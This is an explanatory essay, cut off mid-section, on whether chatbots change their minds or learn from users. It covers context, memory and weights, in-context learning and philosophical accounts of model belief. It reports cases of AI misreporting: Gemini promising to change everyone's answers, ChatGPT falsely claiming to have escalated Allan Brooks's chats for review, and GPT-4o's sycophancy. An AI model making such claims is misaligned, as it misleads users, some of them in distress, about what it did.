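# Do Language Models Change Their Minds, and Do They Learn from Their Users?

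## How a language model answers, and where a change can be stored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, and the training produces a long list of numbers that the program uses to calculate what is likely to come next in any piece of text. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google) are chatbots that run on such models. When people dispute a chatbot's answer, it often gives way. This looks like a change of mind, and people naturally assume that the chatbot has also learned something it will carry into its next conversation. That raises two separate questions: whether a language model holds positions that an argument could change, and whether anything in a conversation reaches the model that other people use, or a later version of it. The answers to both depend on how the model produces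 a reply.

### From a conversation to a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which "right", "around" or "back" would complete equally well. Software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even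 at a temperature of zero.

In symbols:

y ~ p_θ(y | c, x)

Here x is the question and y is the reply, which the software draws from the probabilities on the right. The context, c, is all the other text the model receives when it produces the reply. It includes the conversation so far, so talking to a model changes c. The weights, θ, are the numbers inside the model, which change only during training and not in ordinary use.

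A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A reply that opens with "You're right" is therefore likely to continue differently from one that opens with "No". Even if the two openings were almost equally likely, the model can follow "You're right" with a long, well-reasoned concession.

Nothing carries over inside the model from one message to the next, either. OpenAI, in its documentation for developers, calls each request for text independent and stateless, which means that the history has to go in again with every new message. Even when OpenAI stores the conversation on its own servers, it bills developers for all the earlier tokens as fresh input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call Claude from their own software, adds a telling detail: the programmer may write Claude's earlier turns. A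 program can send a history in which Claude conceded a point ten minutes ago, and the model will receive that concession on the same footing as a real one, although no model ever made it. (Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the history on its side between requests. It deletes the history within an hour of its last use.)

Besides the user's messages, the context includes a system prompt, which chatbot companies put at the front to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its programming tool, the system prompt always loads first and users never see it. The context also includes documents, search results and other tool output, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, and the reasoning text that many models generate before they answer. Current Claude models take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates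 to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the app can ask the model for a summary and replace the original with it, which risks losing details. A point that a user won early in a very long chat may be reduced to a line in the summary or left out.

A developer runs many conversations at once on the same weights. Each running conversation is called an instance of the model. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude differs from a human being in that, among other things, it can lack persistent memory and many instances of it can run at once. If one instance concedes that a user is right, that concession does not reach the others.

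### How training sets the weights

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model practises predicting text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example "Mary had". The model gets "Mary" and predicts the next word. The training software compares the prediction with the word that follows, adjusts the weights slightly to make "had" more likely, and moves on to the third word. This cycle of guessing, checking and updating is the "learning" in "machine learning". A chatbot does not learn in this sense during a chat, even if it thanks the user for teaching it something.

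Post-training then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. The model generates responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal may reflect whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it, and the developer decides how much each signal counts.

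This kind of post-training can have a large effect. According to UT Austin's lecture *How models are made*, human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion weights and this post-training, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and only pretraining. The raters judged helpfulness on one set of prompts, so their preference does not show that the smaller model was more capable.

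Post-training also determines much of how a model responds when a user objects. If training rewards agreeable replies, it will change the weights so that the model tends to give way, whether or not the objection is sound. This fault is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It is the main reason to be careful with claims that a chatbot "came round" to a user's view.

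At the end of training the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint, which it can then put into service. Releasing an updated model means switching users from one checkpoint to another. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model ID never change and that an updated version gets a new ID. Programmers who use those IDs can therefore know which checkpoint they are using, but users of a consumer app often can't. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. Behaviour can also change slightly without a new checkpoint because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the software around the model, such as safety filters, sometimes changes.

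If a developer trained a model on a particular conversation, the weights might hold that conversation. OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of their training data and only adjust their weights to reflect patterns. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but the adjusted weights can still reproduce some training text. The UT Austin lecture cites a review of a well-known programming benchmark in which leading models recited a problem's text, or its official solution, when given only the problem's identification number. A model is much less likely to recite a single private chat than those texts, which came from popular public code repositories, but the mechanism does not rule it out.

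### Three places where a change can be kept

Suppose that something about a chatbot's answers does change. The change has to sit somewhere, and there are only three candidates.

| Where the change sits | What puts it there | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Anyone who adds text: the user, the company, a search tool, the model's own replies | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the window | One instance |
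| Memory store: notes or past chats kept outside the model | The app, which saves text and puts it back into the context later | Until the user or the app deletes or replaces it | Later conversations of the same user or project |
| Weights | The developer, by training | As long as the developer serves that checkpoint, and longer if later versions build on it | Everyone who uses that checkpoint |

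A memory store works through the context. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, the app adds the note to a new conversation before the user's first message. The model's weights are the same on both days. The user feels as though the model has got to know them, and that may be good enough for practical purposes, but Claude hasn't changed for anyone else.

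The last column of the table has one important exception, the system prompt. It is part of the context, but the company can put the same one into every conversation, so changing it affects everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI changed both the system prompt and the weights within two days. It had finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on a Friday, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company edited the system prompt, which quickly softened the problem but left the faulty weights in place. On Monday it began restoring the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours.

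A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it can give the model new information to use in its answers. If a user pastes a contract into a chat, the model can answer questions about it even though the contract was never in its training data. It can't do so in the next chat unless someone pastes the contract again. The UT Austin lecture teaches that prompts change what a model does and never what it knows, which is right about the weights but goes too far about the answers.

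### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers "yes" to a certain yes-or-no question 30% of the time in a fresh chat. After a user argues for "yes" for an hour, the model answers "yes" 80% of the time in that chat. If the user then opens a new chat, the model answers "yes" 30% of the time again.

Those percentages come from asking the same model the same question many times, with the same context, and counting the answers. A user usually sees only one answer, which is a poor guide to the percentages. If the chance of "yes" is 30%, asking in two fresh chats will give "no" and then "yes" in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, even though no one has argued with the model and nothing has changed.

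Researchers often prefer log-odds to percentages. The odds of "yes" are the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For 30% the odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 and the log-odds are −0.85. For 80% the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and the log-odds are +1.39. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The hour of argument raised the log-odds by about 2.2, multiplying the odds by a little over nine. Percentages obscure the size of this change because the same increase in log-odds moves them less near 0 and 100. The increase that takes this model from 30% to 80% would take one that starts at 1% only to about 9%.

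In the new chat, c no longer contains the hour of argument and θ has not changed, so the log-odds are back at −0.85. If the app had saved a note that this user has made a strong case for "yes", the user's next chat would start with that note in its context and might give 45% (log-odds −0.20), while a stranger's chat would still give 30%. If the developer had trained on many such conversations and released a new checkpoint, a fresh chat might give 60% (log-odds +0.41) to everybody, including people who never argued about it. One "yes" in a new chat does not show which of these has happened. Asking repeatedly, with memory switched off, from a second account and on a known version of the model, would help a great deal in distinguishing them.

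*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) writes the first kind of change as p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c), where ∅ is an empty context. The paper counts this as a shift in the model's stated belief, meaning the response the model gives when asked what it believes. This definition covers only output, so a model that answers "yes" in 30% of chats does not necessarily hold any belief with 30% confidence.

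### Learning within the context

A change in a model's answers caused by text in its context, with no change to its weights, goes by the name of in-context learning. Log-odds are useful here because, on one influential account, they turn the process into addition. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the model as if it were weighing a hypothesis h against its opposite h′ by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

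ln [ p(h | text) / p(h′ | text) ] = ln [ p(h) / p(h′) ] + ln [ p(text | h) / p(text | h′) ]

The first term on the right is the model's starting point, which is −0.85 in the invented example. The second term measures how much better h predicts the text in the context than h′ does. The hour of argument contributed about 2.2 to this term.

To test this, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular character would, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". As the number of examples grew, these probabilities changed slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, then levelled off. Across five characters, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities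 at 0.98 on data held back from the fitting. The fitting also covered direct interventions on the model's internal activity.

Later examples add less than earlier ones. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a closely related formula in which the log-odds, leaving aside a floor and a ceiling on accuracy, are b + γN^(1−α). Here b is the initial scepticism, N is the length of the context, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is how quickly that strength fades. If b is −0.85 in the invented example, γ and α are both 0.5, and N is the number of messages, the model reaches 50% after three messages and needs seventeen more to reach 80%.

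The sample exchanges in the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues gave the model evidence about what sort of speaker was producing the assistant's half of the text, and its answers shifted to match. The exchanges contained no argument that life has no meaning. An hour of argument might change a chatbot's answers in the same way, by making the transcript look more and more like one in which the assistant gives in, or it might work because the arguments are good. *Belief or Circuitry?* raises the possibility that a model in this situation merely copies patterns from recent tokens. A well-fitting curve cannot decide between these explanations on its own, because N measures only the amount of text, not whether it is right.

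## The Gemini tariff conversation and what models say about their own learning

### The exchange

The blogger dynomight wrote on an online forum about an acquaintance who had spent a few hours explaining to a chatbot, "for other users", why it was wrong about tariffs. Dynomight objected that this doesn't work. The acquaintance replied that the model had thanked them and said it was changing its answer. Dynomight said the model was lying, and the acquaintance answered that the model had just confirmed it wasn't.

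Dynomight said the model was Gemini when asked, but was not sure of the version. The exchange probably dates from the late summer or autumn of 2025. One commenter guessed Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another remarked that Anthropic had recently started asking users for permission to train on their conversations. Anthropic began asking at the end of August 2025.

By dynomight's account, the model said that the tariff material had convinced it, and that it had therefore decided to change its answers to everyone from that moment on. The acquaintance then gave it the argument that this was impossible, apparently by pasting in dynomight's messages. The model replied with a similar story and claimed it had been saying this all along. Dynomight next sent screenshots in which the same model contradicted itself. The acquaintance pasted those into the original conversation too, got another explanation, and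 seems to have ended up trusting dynomight less. This account is second-hand, and one commenter asked to see the full conversation.

The user entered every objection in the same conversation that had produced the claim. By then the context contained hours of friendly correction and several of the model's own promises, so a reply consistent with those promises was a likely continuation.

### What the commenters made of it

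Dynomight thought it was impossible for the model to learn from the conversation. This is right about the time of the chat itself, since nothing in a chat alters the model's weights.

Another commenter thought that a model can be "something like convinced" within a single conversation. Someone asked whether that differs meaningfully from having triggered a "sycophancy mode". The reply was that neither phrase describes what happens inside the model, and that anyone who thinks a model can't be convinced should say which part of convincing is missing. That is a fair demand, but meeting it requires experiments that compare good arguments with mere insistence. Even if sound arguments had truly persuaded the model, the change would have applied only to that one chat, which wouldn't have helped the acquaintance, who was doing this for other people's sake.

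The best reply was that a company could, in principle, teach a later model something from a single chat. A developer with permission to use the conversation could rephrase it many times, or combine it with related and contrasting text, to turn a small amount of training data into a large amount. The commenter thought Claude would "absolutely not" know if Anthropic were doing this, unless the practice had begun long enough ago. But Anthropic could be doing it without Claude knowing.

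This reply separates whether the model's claim is true from whether the model is in a position to make it. It still doesn't justify what Gemini told the acquaintance, because any such change would come later, by the company's choice, and might go in an unwelcome direction. For example, the commenter who asked to see the conversation hoped that other AIs could learn from it, meaning that developers would improve how models talk to users who misunderstand them. A developer who trained on the tariff chat for that purpose would teach the next model not to make such promises, and might leave its views on tariffs unchanged.

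One commenter defended the acquaintance's picture. According to the commenter, Gemini marks some sessions as "critical" and uses them for rapid, global updates. The exact frequency is supposedly classified, but lies between one session in 10,000 and one in 100,000. More common "high impact" sessions are said to go into a store for training. The commenter got the frequency from Gemini itself, and also cited Google's release notes for programmers who use Gemini as evidence that new versions can appear as often as weekly. Release dates don't show which conversations, if any, went into a version. It is also odd that Gemini's output gave a range for a number it described as classified. Even if the figures were right, an ordinary session would have at most a 0.01% chance of being critical, which would hardly support a promise that this particular one had changed the answers for everybody.

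### Why a model's report about its own learning is weak evidence

A model generates the sentence "I am updating my answer for everyone" the same way it generates any other, and writing it does not trigger an update. Much of the text that models learn from was written by people, who do learn from long arguments and say so at the end. After several hours of patient explanation, thanks and a promise to do better are a natural continuation.

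The model also can't see what the company does with conversations unless somebody puts that information into its context. This includes whether the company will keep the chat, whether the user has opted out of training, and whether anyone will select the chat for training. Anthropic is fairly open about how little it includes. In *System Prompts* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude Opus 4.7 that the model has no access to Anthropic's product documentation and that details may have changed since the prompt was last edited.

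The model also cannot rely on what it learned in training, because its training data are older than its release. The Opus 4.7 prompt is dated 16 April 2026 and puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at January 2026. If Anthropic had changed its rules on training in March, the model would have had only the old ones to rely on. A company can fill such a gap by adding information to the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which explains that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The notice states that it is Claude's only source of information about these events.

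Bayes' rule makes the weakness exact. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on this ratio:

P( model says it is learning | it is ) / P( model says it is learning | it is not )

Suppose that after a long and friendly correction, a model promises to update in 70% of cases. Its reply depends on the weights, the context and the question, not on the company's later decision about training. The chance of a promise is therefore 70% whether or not the company will train on the chat. The likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the promise should not change a reader's log-odds that training will happen. Asking the model to confirm adds no evidence either, though the second answer may look firmer because the first promise is now part of the context.

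The ratio can differ from 1 when a developer has put relevant facts into the prompt or the training. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's constitution, which mentions that Claude can lack persistent memory, plays a crucial part in training and directly shapes what Claude does. A Claude model that tells a user it has no lasting memory may well be right because it is repeating what Anthropic wrote about it. The reliability of its answer then depends on how accurate and current Anthropic's text is.

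A model's reports about its context deserve more trust, since it has that text available when it answers. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations. The published prompt no longer mentioned the tool, yet the model described detailed rules for using it. Asked where the rules came from, the model answered that they were in an unpublished part of its context, alongside notes on the memory system and instructions for searching past chats. The model may have invented this too, but an unpublished section would explain how it could describe a tool missing from the published prompt. Gemini had no comparable source for information about which sessions Google regards as critical.

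### The promise to Allan Brooks

ChatGPT made similar promises to Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe, over a very long series of chats in 2025, that he had made mathematical breakthroughs with its help. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later analysed the conversations. According to Futurism's account of his analysis, once Brooks realised that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, he tried to file a report so that OpenAI could fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other users, which is nearly what dynomight's acquaintance wanted.

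According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It then said several times that multiple critical flags had been submitted from within the session and that the conversation was now marked for human review as a high-severity incident. Brooks was more careful than the acquaintance and asked for proof. According to Futurism, ChatGPT answered that phrases such as "report yourself" and "escalate this" automatically trigger a critical moderation flag, and that it had also triggered the flag manually.

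Adler found that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review. It also cannot tell whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. So ChatGPT made up its claim to have filed a report, and it had no basis for its claim about automatic flags, whether or not those systems had flagged the conversation. Like the request for confirmation in the tariff case, the request for proof failed because it went to the model, which answered with more text.

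Someone lost a few hours to the tariff conversation, but Brooks was in distress, and a person who believes the safety team already has a report has less reason to send one. Adler recommended that companies stop misleading users about what their chatbots can do. Brooks has since sued OpenAI over the harm he says ChatGPT caused him, in what the Tech Justice Law Project describes as a coordinated proceeding in the California state courts.

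### Lying or confabulating

Dynomight's first reaction was that the model was lying, and Futurism used the same word about ChatGPT's promises to Brooks. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false in order to deceive. Dynomight also called the model's later explanations confabulation, a term from neurology for when some patients with memory loss fill a gap with a false account without intending to deceive anyone. That word fits better because there is no sign that Gemini's false statements involved knowing the truth and choosing to hide it.

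The comparison with confabulation is imperfect, because a patient who confabulates has usually lost the memory in question. Dynomight's screenshots showed the same model contradicting its promise elsewhere. If it could give the correct account in another chat, the information was available to it, even though it wrote something else in the tariff conversation. A transcript can't show whether the model in any sense registered its promise as false while writing it, because that depends on its internal activity.

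Some model behaviour comes closer to lying. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert claims it knows to be false. Better information from the developer might prevent a confabulated promise, but it wouldn't prevent these false claims, because they come from an instruction.

### What developers tell their models to say

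In 2023, around the time of Claude 2, the writer Tim Boucher asked Anthropic how its model learns and included some of Claude's statements, such as "I will keep using such critiques and feedback to guide my development." A support agent gave him a much better account than Claude had. The agent explained that a user can steer Claude within a conversation, but that this is only "that instance of Claude adapting" to what is in its context window, with no change to the model as a whole. The agent added that Anthropic did use feedback to improve Claude, and that by default it did not train on users' chats (a policy it has since changed). Boucher concluded that Claude was breaking its own principle of honesty.

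Anthropic later wrote part of this answer into the published system prompts for its apps. In the *System Prompts* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic instructs Claude to tell dissatisfied users that "it cannot retain or learn from the current conversation", and that they can send Anthropic feedback by pressing the thumbs-down button. Willison noted the sentence when these models came out in May 2025. The same prompts also state that Claude keeps no information across chats and doesn't know what other conversations it might be having.

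That sentence doesn't fully correct the tariff promise. It applies when a user seems unhappy or is rude, but dynomight's acquaintance was pleased and felt thanked. It is also too strong, because a model does adapt within a conversation, as the support agent had explained. And it is hard to reconcile with the thumbs-down button, which is a way for the conversation to reach the company.

By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's *System Prompts* still included the sentence for Opus 4 and 4.1, but the prompts for the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 kept the mention of the thumbs-down button and dropped the words about not learning. Anthropic gave no reason. One plausible explanation is that "cannot retain" was becoming untrue of the product, even if it was still true of the weights. The Opus 4.7 prompt lists searching past chats and generating memory from chat history as features users can switch on.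 It also requires Claude to check for a suitable tool before denying that it has access to memory or past conversations, whereas about a year earlier Anthropic had Claude deny that it retains anything. A more recent prompt from Anthropic, which mentions Fable 5.2, lists the same two memory features.

These later instructions deal with memory, where the model can look something up. The published Opus 4.7 prompt has no instruction on what Claude should say about whether the company will train on a conversation. The unpublished parts that Willison found may contain one.

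### What an accurate answer would have to include

A model asked "will you learn from this?" would have to answer separately for the current conversation, the user's later chats and the model that everyone uses. It could answer with some confidence about the current conversation, and about later chats if it can check the memory settings. It can rule out an immediate change to the model that everyone uses, but should admit that it doesn't know what the company will do later. The developer would have to supply the current rules on training, much as Anthropic supplied the notice about export controls, and keep them up to date.

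A consumer chatbot with a memory feature might answer, "What you've told me can affect my replies in this chat. If memory is on, the app may save some of it for your later chats, and you can check that in your settings. I can't change the answers other people get. Depending on your settings, the company may train future models on chats like this one, but I can't see whether it will use yours or what a later model would learn from it. You can tell the company about this with the feedback button."

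A careful developer would add a warning about that button. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Feedback Triggers Full Conversation Storage*, the company stores the entire conversation when a user rates a single reply.

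## Whether models behave as if they hold beliefs

One commenter on the tariff story asked which part of being convinced is missing in a chatbot. The usual answer is belief. If the model never held an opinion about tariffs, hours of argument could not have changed it.

### The argument that a model is only an algorithm

A sceptic can put the case in four steps:

1. A model runs the same function, with the same weights, on every query.
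2. Once it has produced a reply, the model retains nothing of the exchange.
3. To change one's mind is to give up one belief and keep another in its place.
4. A model keeps nothing, so it had no belief to change. It gave a different output because it received a different input.

A language model is a fixed function, but it doesn't follow that it can't change its mind. Bayes' rule is also a fixed function. It takes a prior credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) and some evidence, and returns a new credence. Someone who followed it perfectly would apply the same function all their life and still change their mind whenever the evidence warranted it.

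A person can update on evidence without storing the new credence, which answers a sceptic who objects that this person stores it whereas a model stores nothing. Suppose Anna and Ben both give a claim a 30% chance, then hear two independent pieces of evidence. Each piece is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it triples the odds. Anna updates as she goes, from 30% to 56% and then to 79%, and forgets the evidence. Ben keeps his 30%, writes the evidence in a diary, and applies Bayes' rule to the 30% and the whole diary whenever someone asks. If asked after each piece, he gives the same answers as Anna, 56% and then 79% (odds of 0.43 × 3 × 3, or about 3.9).

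A chatbot is like Ben in that its weights supply the starting point and its context serves as the diary. Without the diary, Ben goes back to 30%, just as a chatbot goes back to its starting point in a new chat. This is a severe limit on memory, but it would be odd to say that Ben didn't believe the claim while he had the diary in front of him.

Training also leaves lasting dispositions in a model's weights. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will do so tomorrow, in other people's chats and when the question is worded differently. People believe many things they aren't thinking about, so these dispositions could also count as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a single run. The sceptic's second step can establish only that such updates don't last.

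This reply removes an objection, but it doesn't show that models believe anything. A thermostat also computes a fixed function of its input, and nobody thinks it changes its beliefs when the temperature drops. Models also depart from Bayes' rule in ways that matter when a user pushes back.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) doubt that Bayes' rule applies to current language models, even as a standard they fail to meet. The rule governs responses to evidence, which people get by perceiving the world or by learning from others. A language model on its own perceives nothing, so it is unclear what its evidence would be. Developers can change a model's beliefs by further training or by editing its weights, but Hofweber and colleagues regard this as a change made from outside, without any reasoning by the model. Their doubt seems hasty when applied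 to conversations, because a user who argues with a chatbot is telling it things, which is one of the two sources of evidence they recognise in people.

### Electronics and prediction

Some sceptical arguments don't depend on memory. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that digital electronics fully accounts for what happens inside a computer, and that the computer contains no beliefs. But a complete account of a brain in terms of cells and chemistry wouldn't mention beliefs either. To treat the two cases differently, the sceptic needs a reason why neurons can give rise to beliefs and circuits can't. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) states the opposing assumption that different physical materials can realise the same mental state. The simplest way to defend this assumption is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by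 what it does in a system. Functionalism is controversial, and someone who rejects it can still deny that any computer has beliefs, however it behaves.

Murray Shanahan argues differently in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do so. Tracking the truth might help a model predict text in the same way, and experiments would be needed to find out whether any given model does this.

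Shanahan's full position is milder than that one line. He distinguishes the bare model from the whole system built around it, and allows that the idea of the whole system having beliefs at least makes sense. But a simple chatbot has no way to check whether something is true. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), his example is a pot that may or may not be full of water, which a person could walk over and look at. As developers add images, and then a robot's camera and limbs, the need for caution about the word "belief" gradually lessens. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), also by Shanahan, extends this to other ways of consulting the outside world. By that standard, a chatbot that can look up trade statistics is a better candidate for having beliefs about tariffs than one that can only continue the conversation.

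### What would count as a belief

Some people see human-like cognition in language models, while others see shallow pattern matching. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute this dispute to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are. So it helps to know what each side would accept as evidence.

Interpretationism sets the weakest requirements for having beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a summary of the view by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, there is no further fact about what the system believes. This makes the question testable, but it may also attribute beliefs to too many things. One could predict a thermostat's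 behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder. An interpretationist can answer that "it switches on below 20" predicts the thermostat equally well, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. No such short description is available for a chatbot.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats the systems people talk to as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they have real beliefs and desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. That is a fair objection for philosophers, but quasi-beliefs are enough for anyone who wants to predict what a chatbot will do next.

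Other accounts also require the system to represent the world internally. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider several theories of representation, including ones based on information, causes, structure and biological-style function, and conclude that language models meet key conditions of each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) resists inferring a mind from representation. It discusses the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words have truth conditions because the model produces them by mapping its internal states onto the world. Even if that is right, the fact that a model's words are about the world does not show that the model has mental states.

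Herrmann and Levinstein offer the most usable checklist of criteria, four in all, for when something inside a model, such as a pattern in its internal activity, should count as belief-like.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true |
| Coherence | It respects logic and survives rewording | It treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike |
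| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | One method reads it for cities and for the sizes of numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | If a researcher flips "umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, the model stops recommending the umbrella |

All four criteria come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't require a model to meet them perfectly, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. They also warn against relying on any criterion alone. Truth probes are simple classifiers that try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. They can score well on accuracy but fail on sentences containing "not". A probe could also get most test questions right by tracking a property such as "true and easy to verify online" instead of truth. There was already some evidence against uniformity, because other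 researchers had found that even positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different directions of truth inside a model.

In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, which was partly why they wanted to look inside models. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings, and money may not affect its choices.

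### Belief answers to truth

Hofweber and colleagues add the requirement that a belief must be defective if it is false, which neither good predictions nor internal representations guarantee. A reader can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. Even a mind has representations that aren't beliefs. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake if this turns out to be false, but someone who believes it has.

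On this account, a model that has only been through pretraining probably has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world. Its internal states are supposed to help predict text, and a false picture that predicted the text better would serve that function. Hofweber and colleagues argue that post-training can change this when developers reward truthful answers, because the model's states acquire a new function and truth becomes part of the standard for judging them. They concede that human raters reward what they take to be true, even when it is false. The difficulty gets worse if raters also reward agreement, because the states would then function partly to win the user's approval. A sycophantic concession about tariffs would then be a poor candidate for a belief, even if the model repeated it consistently.

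If a model can believe things, it may believe them more or less strongly. Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure this by asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

cr(p) = as(p) / ( as(p) + ds(p) )

Here cr(p) is the model's credence in p, as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent ("yes", "indeed" and so on), and ds(p) is the total probability of replies that dissent. The formula leaves out evasions. In a made-up example, a model that gives 45% to assent, 15% to dissent and 40% to remarks about not having opinions has a credence of 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%. The definition covers only what the authors call revealed belief, so it would fail for a model that lied.

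They also explain why credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, using an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p. If we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, the total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever claim is true. Lowering both credences to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.50. Incoherent credences like these reduce accuracy whichever claim is true, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to avoid them. A model that fails this test may be irrational, but it may also have accurately learned its pretraining text, which often contradicts itself.

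Keeling and Street are more doubtful that such numbers measure credences. They think that researchers mean it literally when they attribute confidence to models, and that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven. Even if models do have them, the methods for measuring them might not work. One method is to ask the model how confident it is, but its answer is a random draw. Another is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. But the count depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are, and changing the temperature doesn't make the model more sure of the facts. If "yes" and "no" were its only options, a model that answers "yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2.

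Keeling and Street suggest avoiding the problem by sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, and drawing from all possible tokens. But they still see no established mechanism by which a credence, if the model has one, would show up reliably in the counts. Reading the probabilities directly doesn't settle the question either, because they are probabilities of the next token rather than degrees of confidence in a claim about the world.

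### One number behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict how a model would answer many different questions about the same case. This approach avoids treating any one answer as the belief itself, a practice that was the source of much of Keeling and Street's worry.

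Smolin and Wilder used three domains. In the medical domain, a model read a patient's profile from a US national health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judged one of the players. In the science domain, it read the materials of a social science survey experiment and judged whether the average outcome would be higher in condition A or condition B.

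For each domain they took 500 cases and asked nine models for 16 outputs on every case. Three of the outputs were a probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these combined four levels of stakes with three wordings. At one level, for instance, they told the model in the first wording to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In the second, they offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point if not. In the third, they said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

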